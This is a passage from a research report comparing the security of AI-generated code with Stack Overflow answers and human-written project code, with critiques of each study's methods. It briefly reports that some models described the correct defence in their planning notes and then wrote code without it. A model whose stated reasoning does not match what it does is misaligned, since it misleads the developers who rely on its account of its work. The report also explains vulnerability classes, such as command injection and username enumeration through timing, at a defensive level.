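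Another possible explanation is that the models imitated flaws in the code they were asked to continue. *SoK* (2025) tested this on six newer models, using 200 vulnerable functions and their patched versions. The models reproduced vulnerabilities at nearly the same rate whether they received vulnerable or patched code. The measured effect ranged from 1.0% to 5.5%, depending on the model, and was not statistically significant. Flawed surrounding code therefore seems to have little influence on these models, though it may have influenced Copilot and Codex more.

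### Changing the training data

The best way to test whether training data cause flaws is to change only the data. Improta, Tufano and colleagues did this in *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) with DeepSeek-Coder, a small open model. They gathered 4.4 million Python functions from public projects and ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, which found a security or quality problem in 4.98% of them. They then further trained one copy of the model on all the functions and another on only those without detected problems or syntax errors.

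Each copy then wrote its own version of the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep found problems in 5.85% of the functions from the model trained on everything and 2.16% of those from the model trained on the cleaned data. The two solved about the same share of a standard set of programming problems, 51% and 50%, so the cleaning greatly reduced detected problems without making the model noticeably worse at programming.

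The effect on security was smaller. Most of the problems detected were issues such as useless code or missing parentheses. Security problems fell by 45%, from about 5,030 with the first model (6.87% of 73,251 problems) to about 2,760 with the second (12.29% of 22,466), while problems of all kinds fell by 69%. One possible reason for the smaller fall in security problems is that DeepSeek-Coder had already been trained on two trillion tokens of code and text, which the team couldn't clean.

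Improta and colleagues also used Semgrep both to clean the data and to judge the results. The experiment therefore can't show what happened to flaws that Semgrep doesn't detect, and some of the flaws it does detect are harmless. In the paper's main example, the first model hashes a vehicle's listing number with MD5 and the second uses SHA-256. Unlike a password, a listing number hardly needs to be kept secret, and SHA-256 would be almost as bad as MD5 for hashing passwords.

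The result agrees with other work. Improta and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Cotroneo and colleagues varied the amount of vulnerable code in small training sets, and more of it led to more vulnerable output. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a systematic review, counts ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to insecure generated code. Some of those papers only compare the training data with the output, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the data.

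There is good evidence that models pick up flaws from their training data. But none of these experiments removed only the forum posts, or only the projects that had copied them, so the forum's contribution is still unknown.

### When models learn the correction

Models also learn from code and advice that correct old mistakes. Rashidi asked open-weight models to write password storage in Python, JavaScript and Go, and all 41 answers used bcrypt or another slow hash designed for passwords, even though the models had old MD5 examples available to learn from. Of six Stack Overflow answers on the same task, one used a slow password hash, one used a bare MD5 or SHA-1 hash, and four matched neither pattern. Six answers are too few to represent the forum.

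Encrypted connections, by far the largest problem in the Android study, may have improved in a similar way. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) tested four models and, under normal conditions, found none of the weaknesses it looked for in some categories related to encryption and secure connections. The paper suggests that open-source code for these tasks often follows standard secure practice and that safety training may also have helped, but it did not test either explanation.

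Rashidi argues that models do well when the safe choice is a familiar library function, and worse when they have to guard against a threat that the request doesn't mention. Passwords and file servers fit this pattern. A developer can replace MD5 with bcrypt by changing one line, and the request makes clear that the task involves passwords. A request for a file server doesn't mention attackers, and the server works without the extra check. The same seems true of programs that put a user's text into a system command, where 5 of the models' 12 answers used a risky method that can let the user add commands.

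The correction for MD5 has also spread more widely than the one for the file server. Programmers have warned against using MD5 for passwords for many years, and plenty of code uses bcrypt instead. On the pages that Akhoundali and colleagues found, the few correct warnings about the file server appeared beside replies that called the code safe. A model trained on those pages would have had much less chance to learn the fix.

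## Is assistant code less secure than the forum answers it replaces?

Models have learned the fix for some flaws but not for others, so their code could be more or less secure overall than the forum's. Several teams have tested this by giving models questions from Stack Overflow, with conflicting results. An early test found slightly fewer flaws in ChatGPT's code than in the forum's, but a much larger one in 2026 found that models did worse. Such results depend on how researchers count flaws and which human code they use for comparison.

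### ChatGPT and old Java answers

In *Just another copy and paste?*, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) ran an early test on security-related Java questions with answers from 2008 to 2017. They gave the full text of each question to a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and asked for code that compiles. They checked the forum code and ChatGPT's code with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, which needed complete Java programs. This requirement removed most of the material, and only 216 of 3,739 forum snippets remained after filtering. The final sample had 108 pairs, each with one forum snippet and one from ChatGPT, covering 87 questions.

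CodeQL reported 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's code and 302 in the forum's. That is about 18% fewer, although the paper says 20%, apparently because it divides the gap by the average of the two counts. (The paper's conclusion also says that ChatGPT produced more vulnerabilities than the forum, which is the reverse of its results.)

The difference may be due to chance. Hamer and colleagues compared the two totals with a chi-squared test and got a p-value of 0.02, so a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if the two sources were equally prone to flaws. But this test assumes that flaws are independent, and they tend to cluster in the same snippet. One forum snippet had 24. When the team compared the snippets within each pair using a paired t-test, the p-value was 0.25, which is not statistically significant.

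Slightly more of ChatGPT's snippets had at least one flaw, 87 (81%) compared with 83 (77%) of the forum's. These percentages are the closest figures to *p* in the earlier formula, the chance that a suggestion is insecure. Both are high partly because the team ran CodeQL's rules for code quality as well as those for security. The totals include 13 cases of dead code (code that never runs) on each side, which is seldom dangerous.

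The forum's code and ChatGPT's had mostly the same types of flaw. Of the 25 CWE types CodeQL found, 16 appeared in both, 6 only in the forum's code and 3 only in ChatGPT's. The largest group in both was weak encryption and hashing, with 122 findings for the forum and 95 for ChatGPT. The forum's code had 16 findings for badly seeded random-number generators, and ChatGPT's had none. ChatGPT more often wrote a password or key directly into the code, with 36 findings compared with the forum's 20.

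However, only 25% of the distinct flaws appeared in both the forum's and ChatGPT's snippets for the same question. So ChatGPT was mostly not repeating flaws from the matching forum answer, though it may have learned its flaws from other pages.

### Encryption rules and a larger test

*Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024) covers only Java code that encrypts and decrypts data with the same key. The researchers gave 100 forum questions containing insecure code to GPT-3.5, and only 3 of its answers followed all of the study's security rules. That number rose to 42 when they asked for secure code, and prompts that went through the code line by line fixed another 26. Of 251 forum posts with an accepted answer, only 32 (13%) followed all the rules.

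The 3% and 13% figures do not establish that GPT-3.5 was worse than the forum. The researchers chose the 100 questions because their code was flawed, and a model given flawed code may leave in whatever the person didn't ask it to change. The rules were also strict and forbade CBC, a common encryption mode that Fischer and colleagues accepted in their Android study except between a client and a server, so some code that failed here would have passed there.

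In the largest test of forum questions, popular models wrote less secure code than the forum's members. For *Q&A Eval*, Toran, Ballin and colleagues (2026) gave five models more than 10,000 security-related questions from Stack Overflow and ran three static analysis tools on the Java and Python code. The popular models' code often contained common vulnerability patterns and sometimes had additional problems. They note that this contradicts an earlier study on a similar but smaller dataset, which appears to be the one by Hamer and colleagues.

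The newer result is much less likely to be due to chance because it is based on more than a hundred times as many questions. But a large sample can't correct for a poor measuring tool. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) compared CodeQL with two other widely used static analysis tools and found that their security scores were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. Each tool was better at finding some types of flaw than others, so two teams using different tools could reach opposite verdicts on the same code.

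Whether assistant code is less secure also depends on the task. Rashidi, whose small 2026 test found strong password hashing in all the models' answers, compared 411 samples from nine open-weight models with 117 from the forum. For database queries, 88% of the models' samples and 50% of the forum's kept the user's input separate from the command, which stops an attacker from adding commands of their own. But among the samples checked for passwords or keys written into the code, 36% of the models' had them and none of the forum's did. This agrees with what Hamer and colleagues found for ChatGPT. One possible reason is that a complete example needs some value for the key, while a short forum answer can leave it out.

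Code length may therefore affect both results, since longer code has more room for both secure and insecure patterns. Length was also among the best clues to whether a person or a model had written a sample.

### When the model writes a longer program

A Korea University study of C code shows how much length can matter. In *Human vs AI*, Lee, Ju and colleagues (2026) gave each of 113 Stack Overflow questions three times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. They used only questions posted after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. They compared the models' answers with the first version of each accepted human answer.

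The team looked for uses of C standard library functions that are dangerous when misused. One example is `strcpy`, which copies text without checking whether it fits in the space reserved for it. Text that is too long overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which may let an attacker take over the program. The team then used three static analysis tools to check whether each use was insecure. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the study's figures.

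| | Forum | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky function calls per file | 0.50 | 2.71 | 2.39 | 1.92 |
| Share of those calls flagged as insecure | 54% | 34% | 42% | 44% |
| Flagged calls per file | 0.27 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Flagged calls per 1,000 lines | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 |

The models' code used risky functions far more often than the forum code did, but used them more safely. A file from a model had at least three times as many flagged calls as a file from the forum, though the number per line was almost the same.

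The forum's files averaged fewer than 30 lines, and the models' averaged roughly 70 to 95. The models' files were longer because the team asked for a complete C program, while a forum answer usually contains only the code that solves the problem.

The fairer count depends on what the developer needed. Someone who needed only 30 lines but pastes in 90 takes on unnecessary risk, and the count per file reflects this. Someone who needed a whole program would have had to write the other 60 lines around the forum answer, and might have made mistakes in them. A comparison per task should include those mistakes, but the forum's total leaves them out. To include them, researchers would have to compare finished programs from developers who used each source. Hamer and colleagues came a little closer to this because both snippets in each pair had to compile.

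The forum's 54% comes from only 57 risky calls, so the gap with Gemini's 44% could easily be due to chance. Nobody attacked the programs to confirm that the code the tools flagged was vulnerable. Even so, this is the best evidence on how C code from 2025 models compares with the forum's, and it shows no sign that the models' code is less secure per line.

### Compared with code from real projects

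Developers also write a lot of code without copying from a forum, and assistants replace some of that code. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, therefore used project code as the baseline. They compared 507,044 Python and Java functions from public GitHub projects with versions that three models wrote from each programmer's short description of the function. Two of the models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, are open-weight. The third was GPT-3.5, whose code came from an existing dataset made in April 2023.

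*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), by the same three researchers, adds 280,518 C functions. For C, they replaced GPT-3.5 with gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The Python and Java results are the same in both papers, so the second paper doesn't independently confirm the first. The table gives the share of functions in which Semgrep found at least one security problem.

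| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In Python, the extra findings in the models' code were mostly command injection (CWE-78), in which a program passes text to the operating system in a way that may let an attacker add commands. Semgrep found 2,243 instances in the human code, 13,419 in GPT-3.5's, 10,908 in DeepSeek-Coder's and 7,318 in Qwen2.5-Coder's. Command injection accounts for more than three-quarters of the difference between GPT-3.5's total and the human total.

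Semgrep found more weaknesses in the models' Python code than in the human code, but about the same number of types. It reported 25,678 findings for the human code and between 34,250 and 40,035 for each model's. The findings covered 45 weakness types in the human code, 45 in GPT-3.5's, 43 in DeepSeek-Coder's and 45 in Qwen2.5-Coder's.

The Java code was more varied, with 42 types of weakness in the human code and between 41 and 51 in the models'. DeepSeek-Coder did especially badly, but about 62% of its Java findings were sensitive information written to log files or debugging code left in the program. All three models also wrote passwords and keys into their Java code more often than people did, though Qwen2.5-Coder only slightly more often. The same pattern appeared in the two forum comparisons.

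Counting findings per line makes the models look worse in this study. Human Python functions averaged about 13 lines, while the models' averaged between 4 and 7. Based on these averages, the human code had about 7 findings per thousand lines and the models' code had 20 to 27. GPT-3.5's code had 1.6 times as many findings as the human code in total, but nearly three times as many per line. In the Korean study, counting per line made the models look better because they wrote longer code than people did.

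Another reason to doubt the simple totals is that they weight every finding equally. About half of the human Python findings (13,157) are missing checks for unusual conditions, which Semgrep mostly rates as informational. Without this type of finding, GPT-3.5's total is about three times the human total.

However, the models were at a disadvantage because each received only a description of the function, not the rest of the project. A human programmer could call a project's own function for running commands safely, while the model had to write code that worked alone. This may explain some of the extra command injections, and an assistant that can read the whole project might avoid them. Semgrep matches patterns in the code, so a finding doesn't prove that an attacker controls the text in the command.

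In C, by contrast, Improta and colleagues found more serious problems in the human code, with 13,565 findings in Semgrep's two highest severity levels, compared with 5,941 for gpt-oss-20B, 11,491 for DeepSeek-Coder and 6,580 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Most of the difference came from buffer overflows, which careless use of `strcpy` can cause. Part of the models' advantage arises because their functions were generally shorter. Also, 16% of Qwen2.5-Coder's C outputs were empty or too broken for Semgrep to analyse, so any flaws in them weren't counted.

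*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), by contrast, reports 10.04 CodeQL alerts per thousand lines of AI-generated code and 13.56 for comparable human code. The density of high-risk alerts was about the same. AI-generated code had more alerts than human code in C, about the same number in C# and JavaScript, and fewer in the other languages.

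The two results don't necessarily contradict each other. Improta and colleagues tested everything the models wrote, including code that a developer would have rejected at once. The repository study covered only code that developers had committed, so the worst suggestions may have been rejected before then. Its result therefore combines the chance of an insecure suggestion (*p*) with the chances that a developer accepts the flaw (*a*) and that it survives review (*s*). The studies also used different analysis tools, which may explain some of the gap.

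Most of the code in the function comparison came from models that are at least two years old. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks. Semgrep found security problems in 30.2% of the model's answers and 22.7% of the human versions, although the difference was clear only in Python. The team took the tasks from a set on which the older models had done badly, so neither rate applies to ordinary programming.

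### Which human code to compare with

Project code is a demanding baseline because many of the human functions came from popular repositories, where other people may have reviewed and corrected them, while the models' functions were first attempts. The comparison is most useful for developers who would otherwise have written the code without help. If they would have copied a forum answer instead, that answer is the relevant baseline, even if it is worse than typical project code.

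Researchers then have to decide which answers to use. Lee and colleagues used accepted answers, while Rashidi used any answer with a positive score. Some evidence suggests that this choice matters little. Hong and colleagues classed 1.67% of posts with accepted answers and 1.99% of other answers as insecure. When Jallow and Bugiel repeated the study on newer data in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, the figures were 7.72% and 6.61%. Accepted answers therefore don't seem to be consistently more secure. But only 11% of the tool's flags were correct in the repeat, so these figures can't settle whether the choice matters.

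The age of the answers could matter more. Hamer and colleagues compared a 2023 model with answers written up to 15 years earlier, some before today's security advice was common. This is a fair test of what a developer would have found through a search engine, because old answers stay online, but a poor test of whether a model gives better advice than a forum member would give today. Lee and colleagues used recent questions, but they used each answer as first posted, without any corrections that later readers would have seen.

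Popularity probably matters most, but Hamer, Lee and Rashidi all gave each sampled answer the same weight regardless of how many people had read it. Suppose ten answers explain the same task. Nine are secure and have 1,000 views each, and the tenth is insecure and has 91,000. Then 10% of the answers are insecure, but the insecure answer gets 91% of the views. An assistant that gave insecure code 40% of the time would look four times as bad as the forum if we counted answers, and less than half as bad if we counted views.

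Real answers vary in popularity at least this much. An average over answers would give the widely viewed file server that Akhoundali and colleagues traced the same weight as code nobody had read.

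## Do newer models suggest safer code?

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these comparisons, and the newer ones might write safer code. On one of the hardest tests, the best agents of September 2026 did much better than those of February, but more than half of the September agents' working code still had the flaw the test looked for.

### An early figure of 40%

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues ran an early systematic test of GitHub Copilot. They wrote 89 short, unfinished programs and let Copilot complete each one up to 25 times. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

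The team designed each scenario so that a simple, working completion could contain a particular weakness. The 40% is therefore Copilot's failure rate on risky tasks, and the rate across all its suggestions was presumably much lower. If one task in 20 were this risky and Copilot never failed on the others, 2% of its suggestions would be insecure.

Even for these tasks, the figure could be too low. Pearce and colleagues checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted. They also didn't check whether the programs worked, so a completion that did nothing useful could count as secure.

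Some later prompts based on these scenarios specify an insecure design rather than just leaving room for a flaw. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave seven assistants from around 2024 written descriptions that other researchers had made from the scenarios. One asks for a function that takes an image name from a web address, opens the file with `open()` and sends it back. Google's Gemini followed this insecure design, and CodeQL flagged a path traversal in its code. IBM's watsonx instead used `send_from_directory`, a ready-made function that only sends files from inside a given folder.

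### Scoring the same code for function and security

Newer benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) check whether code is secure as well as whether it works. In *BaxBench* (2025), a model has to write the server side of a small web application. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks, which are ready-made foundations for such programs. The benchmark tests whether each program does its job, then runs prepared exploits against it. Of the 11 models in the original test, even the leading ones rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure.

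Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, applied the same idea to agents working inside real projects. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects, each based on a feature that programmers wrote with a security flaw and later fixed. The team went back to the version before the fix, deleted the feature and asked an agent to write it again. The request described what the feature should do without mentioning the flaw, though the agent's general instructions reminded it to consider security.

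The project's own tests then check whether the feature works, and tests based on the later fix check whether the new code repeats the original flaw. Before using a task, the team confirmed that the programmers' flawed version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and that their fixed version passed both.

One task comes from Django, a popular framework for building websites. The agent has to write `verify_password()`, which compares a password entered at login with the stored hash. Some accounts have no usable password, and the obvious way to handle them is to reject the login immediately. Claude Sonnet 4 did this when it ran in SWE-agent, an agent built for research. The function returns the correct result every time, so it passes the functional tests.

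But good password hashes are deliberately slow, and Django takes about as long to reject a username that doesn't exist as to check a real password. An unusually quick rejection therefore reveals that the account exists. An attacker can try thousands of names, note which ones are rejected quickly, and use the list for spam or password guessing. The secure version prevents this by computing a hash and discarding it before rejecting the login.

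Across all 186 tasks, 57.0% of this agent's solutions worked, but only 11.8% also passed the security tests. As in the Copilot study by Asare and colleagues, the sample contains only code that people had got wrong, so the result doesn't show that the agent was worse than human programmers.

### How the agents changed during 2026

Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* tracks newer models on an extended, 200-task version of SusVibes. Endor Labs sells a security tool for coding agents. The table combines the benchmark's results up to June 2026 with later ones from two posts on the company's blog, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (both Compagna, 2026). The Claude models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, and the GPT models in Codex, OpenAI's agent. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

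| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 59.2% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 40.7% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 43% |
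| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 41.3% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% | 42% |

Early on, Anthropic's models got much better at writing working code, but the code's security hardly changed. Opus 4.6 solved far more tasks than Sonnet 4, but the secure share of its working code was almost the same. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Google's models. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro produced working code twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the tasks that all four models in the study could solve, the secure share fell from 30.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 21.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, averaged over three agent tools.

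The later models did not follow this pattern. By September, more than 40% of the working code from Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra was secure.

Yet Fable 5.1 produced working but insecure code on 49.8% of tasks, compared with 39.2% for Sonnet 4. Such code is the most likely to reach released software, because developers usually notice and reject code that doesn't work. A weak model's failures therefore provide some accidental protection, but it is probably temporary, since a developer whose agent fails will often ask again until something works. The last column is the better guide for finished features, and by that measure Fable 5.1 is much safer.

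The scores also depend on whether Endor Labs counts solutions that an agent copied or remembered. The company excludes them because the fixes are public and a model may have learned them in training. With those solutions included, Opus 5 would score 46.4% on security and Fable 5.1 only 41.3%. A remembered fix protects users as well as any other, but it is little evidence that the model can avoid a flaw nobody has fixed before.

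Scores also depend on the coding tool that runs the model. Endor Labs found that Fable 5.0 scored 19.0% on security in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. Each agent tried each task only once, so the small gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra may be chance, but the gains since the spring are probably too large to be. Nobody appears to have published SusVibes scores for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

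A separate test in July 2026 gave somewhat higher scores for that spring's models. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 200 tasks. He used SusVibes and CyberSecEval, a benchmark of shorter pieces of code. Checkmarx, which sells application security products, paid for the work but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

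The four models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the newer models' answers both worked and avoided the flaw being tested. Endor Labs had scored the same models lower, between 14.5% and 24.0%, perhaps partly because it excludes fixes the models had memorized and doesn't use short snippets.

Kabanov also found several cases in which a model described the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it, so lack of knowledge can't explain every failure.

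### Veracode's autumn update

Veracode, which sells code scanning, has run the longest series of tests. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* covers 80 tasks in which models write ordinary code in Java, JavaScript, Python or C#, without an agent's tools. The prompts don't mention security, and Veracode checks each answer for one of four weaknesses.

The average pass rate hardly changed for a year. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reported about 55%, and Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported 56% in July. The average rose to 62% in October, which Veracode (2026) called the first meaningful gain since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest pass rate, at 73%.

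The gain may be smaller than it looks. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise could come from adding stronger models, as Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. Vonk also found that the published results for each type of weakness don't add up to the headline figure.

| Weakness | Pass rate, July 2026 | Pass rate, October 2026 |
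|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

The October figures average 50.4%, well below 62% and only about one point above July's average. Weighting the four weaknesses differently might explain the gap between 50.4% and 62%, but it can't explain a rise of six points, because none of the four rates rose by more than three.

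Veracode also described 73% as a record, five points above the previous high of 68%, but a year earlier it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 (Veracode, 2025). The difference between 72% and 73% is less than one task on an 80-task test. OpenAI's leading scores have been roughly flat, at 72%, 68% and 73%. Anthropic's Opus models improved more clearly. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports 62% for Opus 4.8 in July, and Opus 5.5 scored 73%.

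Veracode has a commercial interest in the result. As Vonk notes, the company's autumn post concludes that a mid-range model combined with Veracode's scanner beats a top model whose code nobody checks. That may well be true, but Veracode chose the tasks and hasn't published the weights it used to calculate its average.

Veracode's 38% failure rate isn't directly comparable with the 40% that Pearce and colleagues found for Copilot, because the two tests used different tasks, languages and tools. The similarity is a coincidence and doesn't show that five years brought no progress.

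### Which flaws remain

Models do best where safety depends on only one or two lines of code. For example, a program can prevent SQL injection by keeping the user's text separate from the database query, and a strong cipher can replace a weak one without changes elsewhere. Weak encryption and hashing were the most common flaws in the 2023 ChatGPT code that Hamer and colleagues tested, but the models in Veracode's 2026 tests usually got cryptography right.

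Models have improved only slightly at preventing cross-site scripting, even though the fix is often easy. In this attack, someone gets their own script into a page that other people view, for instance by posting it as a comment. In JavaScript, a developer can often prevent this by inserting the comment with `textContent`, which treats it as plain text, instead of `innerHTML`, which treats it as part of the page. Models failed 82% of cross-site scripting tasks in October, down from the 86% that Veracode reported in July 2025.

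Log injection is harder to recognise from a single line. A program might write "login failed for" and a username to its log. An attacker can add a false entry, such as a successful administrator login, by putting a line break in the username. The same line is harmless if the program has already removed line breaks or generated the name itself. The model can only distinguish these cases if it has information about where the text came from, which a short task may not provide, so some of the failures may be false alarms.

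Whether code needs its own authorisation check can depend even more on the rest of the project. One of Endor Labs' tasks comes from Home Assistant, a program for controlling home devices. The agent had to make the error log available through a web address. The original programmers served it as a static file, like a picture, but Home Assistant doesn't require a login for static files, so anyone on the network could read the log. According to Compagna, Fable 5.1 was the only model on the leaderboard to avoid this mistake. It read the code that serves static files, found that this code skipped the login check, and required a login to read the log.

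A forum snippet could hardly have spread that flaw, because serving a static file is safe when the file is public. The other persistent flaws are more like the flaws in forum answers. A snippet can easily contain `innerHTML` or an unfiltered log message. The file server that Akhoundali and colleagues traced lacked an input check, and Verdi and colleagues found that missing input checks were among the most common problems in C++ answers.

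The forum studies can't show whether missing authorisation is more common now. Fischer and colleagues searched only for snippets that call security libraries, and a program that omits the login check contains no such call. Developers in the forum years may have left out authorisation just as often in the code they wrote around the snippets.

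## Why do developers accept insecure code from forums and from assistants?

An insecure suggestion does harm only if a developer accepts it. The chance of acceptance, *a* in the earlier formula, is hard to observe in released software, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers watched people program. Most participants checked only that the code ran, whether it came from a forum or an assistant.

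### Code that works and code that is secure

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016), in *You Get Where You're Looking for*, gave 54 Android developers an unfinished app and four security-related tasks. Each developer was allowed to use only Stack Overflow, only the official Android documentation, only books, or any source. The Stack Overflow group wrote code that was significantly less secure than that of the documentation and book groups, but it produced significantly more working code than the documentation group.

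The researchers decided which source each developer used, so the difference can't come from careless developers preferring the forum. The trade-off also helps explain why the forum was so popular. Developers notice at once when code doesn't work, because an error appears or a button does nothing, but an app that accepts any certificate looks the same as one that checks them.

### Votes, views and reputation

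A careful reader of Stack Overflow might hope to identify secure answers by their votes or authors. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) tested this on Java answers from 2008 to 2017. They kept only snippets that had a near copy elsewhere on the site, which made the sample small enough to label by hand but biased it towards widely read pages. Using criteria from the Android study by Fischer's team, they classified 785 answers as secure and 644 as insecure.

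| Signal | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (upvotes minus downvotes) | 5 | 14 |
| Average views of the page | 18,713 | 36,580 |
| Average number of comments | 2 | 3 |
| Average reputation of the author | 18,654 | 14,678 |
| Share marked as accepted | 38% | 37% |

Insecure answers had higher average scores, but a few very popular posts probably account for most of the gap. When Chen and colleagues compared secure and insecure answers by rank, which limits the influence of extreme values, the scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.97). Page views did differ significantly, but the difference was small. A randomly chosen insecure answer would have more views than a randomly chosen secure one about 55% of the time. The site counts views for the whole page, so they can't help a reader choose between answers on the same page.

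Popular posts still affect how much insecure code people see. Insecure answers make up 45% of the sample, but about 62% when weighted by page views.

Reputation is a slightly better guide to whether an answer is secure than Chen and colleagues suggest. They point out that 71 of the 208 answers (34%) from "trusted users", those with at least 20,000 reputation points, were insecure. That is too high for anyone to copy such answers blindly, but the figures imply that 573 of the 1,221 answers (47%) from everyone else were insecure. (The paper's introduction gives 26 of 72 for trusted users, a similar share.) Members earn most of their reputation on other subjects, so a high score is weak evidence that they understand encryption.

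An answer's date is an even weaker guide to whether it is secure. Insecure answers outnumbered secure ones in 2008, 2009 and 2011, but in the other years they still made up 41% to 47% of the sample. The number of answers that used MD5 peaked in 2014, two years after the Flame malware exploited a weakness in MD5.

Comments can be the most useful information on a forum page, but often none of them points out the security flaw. The largest group of insecure copies was 32 answers with nearly the same code, which accepts any certificate. One answer warned against using the code in production, and six had at least one comment about the flaw. The other 25 gave no sign of a problem, and 13 of the 32 were accepted answers. A developer who compared several of these pages would have found nearly the same code each time and might have taken that as confirmation.

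Chen and colleagues think that many people voted for this code because it was simple and made a connection error go away. If so, they were voting on whether the code fixed their error, not on whether it was secure.

### When copying led to secure code

A password experiment in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers gave 40 computer science students at the University of Bonn up to eight hours to write the registration part of a social network in Java. They told half the students to store passwords securely and told the others that the study was about how easy the programming libraries were to use. Software on the laboratory computers recorded what each student copied and from which website.

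In the study, a solution counted as "secure" if it hashed the passwords in any way. Of the 40 students, 17 copied password-storage code from the web, and 12 of them produced a secure solution. None of the other 23 did.

This doesn't mean that copying in general makes code safer. According to the paper, those 23 students had also copied code, adapting examples for storing ordinary data, such as names and email addresses, to store passwords. Naiakshina and colleagues didn't count this as copying in their comparison. The difference was between students who looked for password code and students who treated a password like any other text. Of the 17 who copied password code, 14 were in the group that the researchers had told to store passwords securely, and all 12 successes came from that group.

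Once the students were looking for password code, they chose fairly well. On three of the 21 websites they used, the most prominent example was weaker than another on the same page, and each time the students took the better one. Nine of the twelve scored 6 out of 7 on the password scale described earlier. One student combined code from four websites and scored only 2. A Stack Overflow example he had used required the developer to supply a salt but didn't show how to make one, so he left the salt out.

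The result is compatible with the Android experiment, partly because the quality of available code depends on the subject. In the sample that Chen and colleagues labelled, 71% of answers about hashing were secure, but only 30% of answers about encrypted connections were. A developer searching for password code in those years would usually have found secure code, while one trying to get rid of a certificate error would usually have found code that switched off the check.

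### What people wrote with an assistant

The best-known experiment on assistants found a similar willingness to accept code that runs. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) recruited 47 people, mostly university students, and gave 33 of them an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, while the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web, so the experiment compared an assistant plus the web with the web alone, which is close to the change developers went through.

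The table shows the share of all participants in each group whose solution had no security mistakes. In the group without an assistant, each person accounts for about seven percentage points.

| Task | Language | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder | Python | 12% | 29% |
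| Add a row to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

The group with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. The paper's abstract says that they wrote "significantly less secure code", but the statistical evidence is weaker. The p-value across all five tasks was 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05, after adjusting for experience, student status and security classes. With the same adjustments, no difference on any single task remained significant after the team corrected for running several tests.

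Simpler tests on individual tasks did find significant differences, but one of them depends on a figure that the paper reports inconsistently. In the database task, 36% of the assistant group wrote code open to SQL injection. The paper's text gives 7% for the other group, while its table gives 21%. The reported p-value of 0.041 fits the 7% figure, but with 21% the difference could easily be due to chance.

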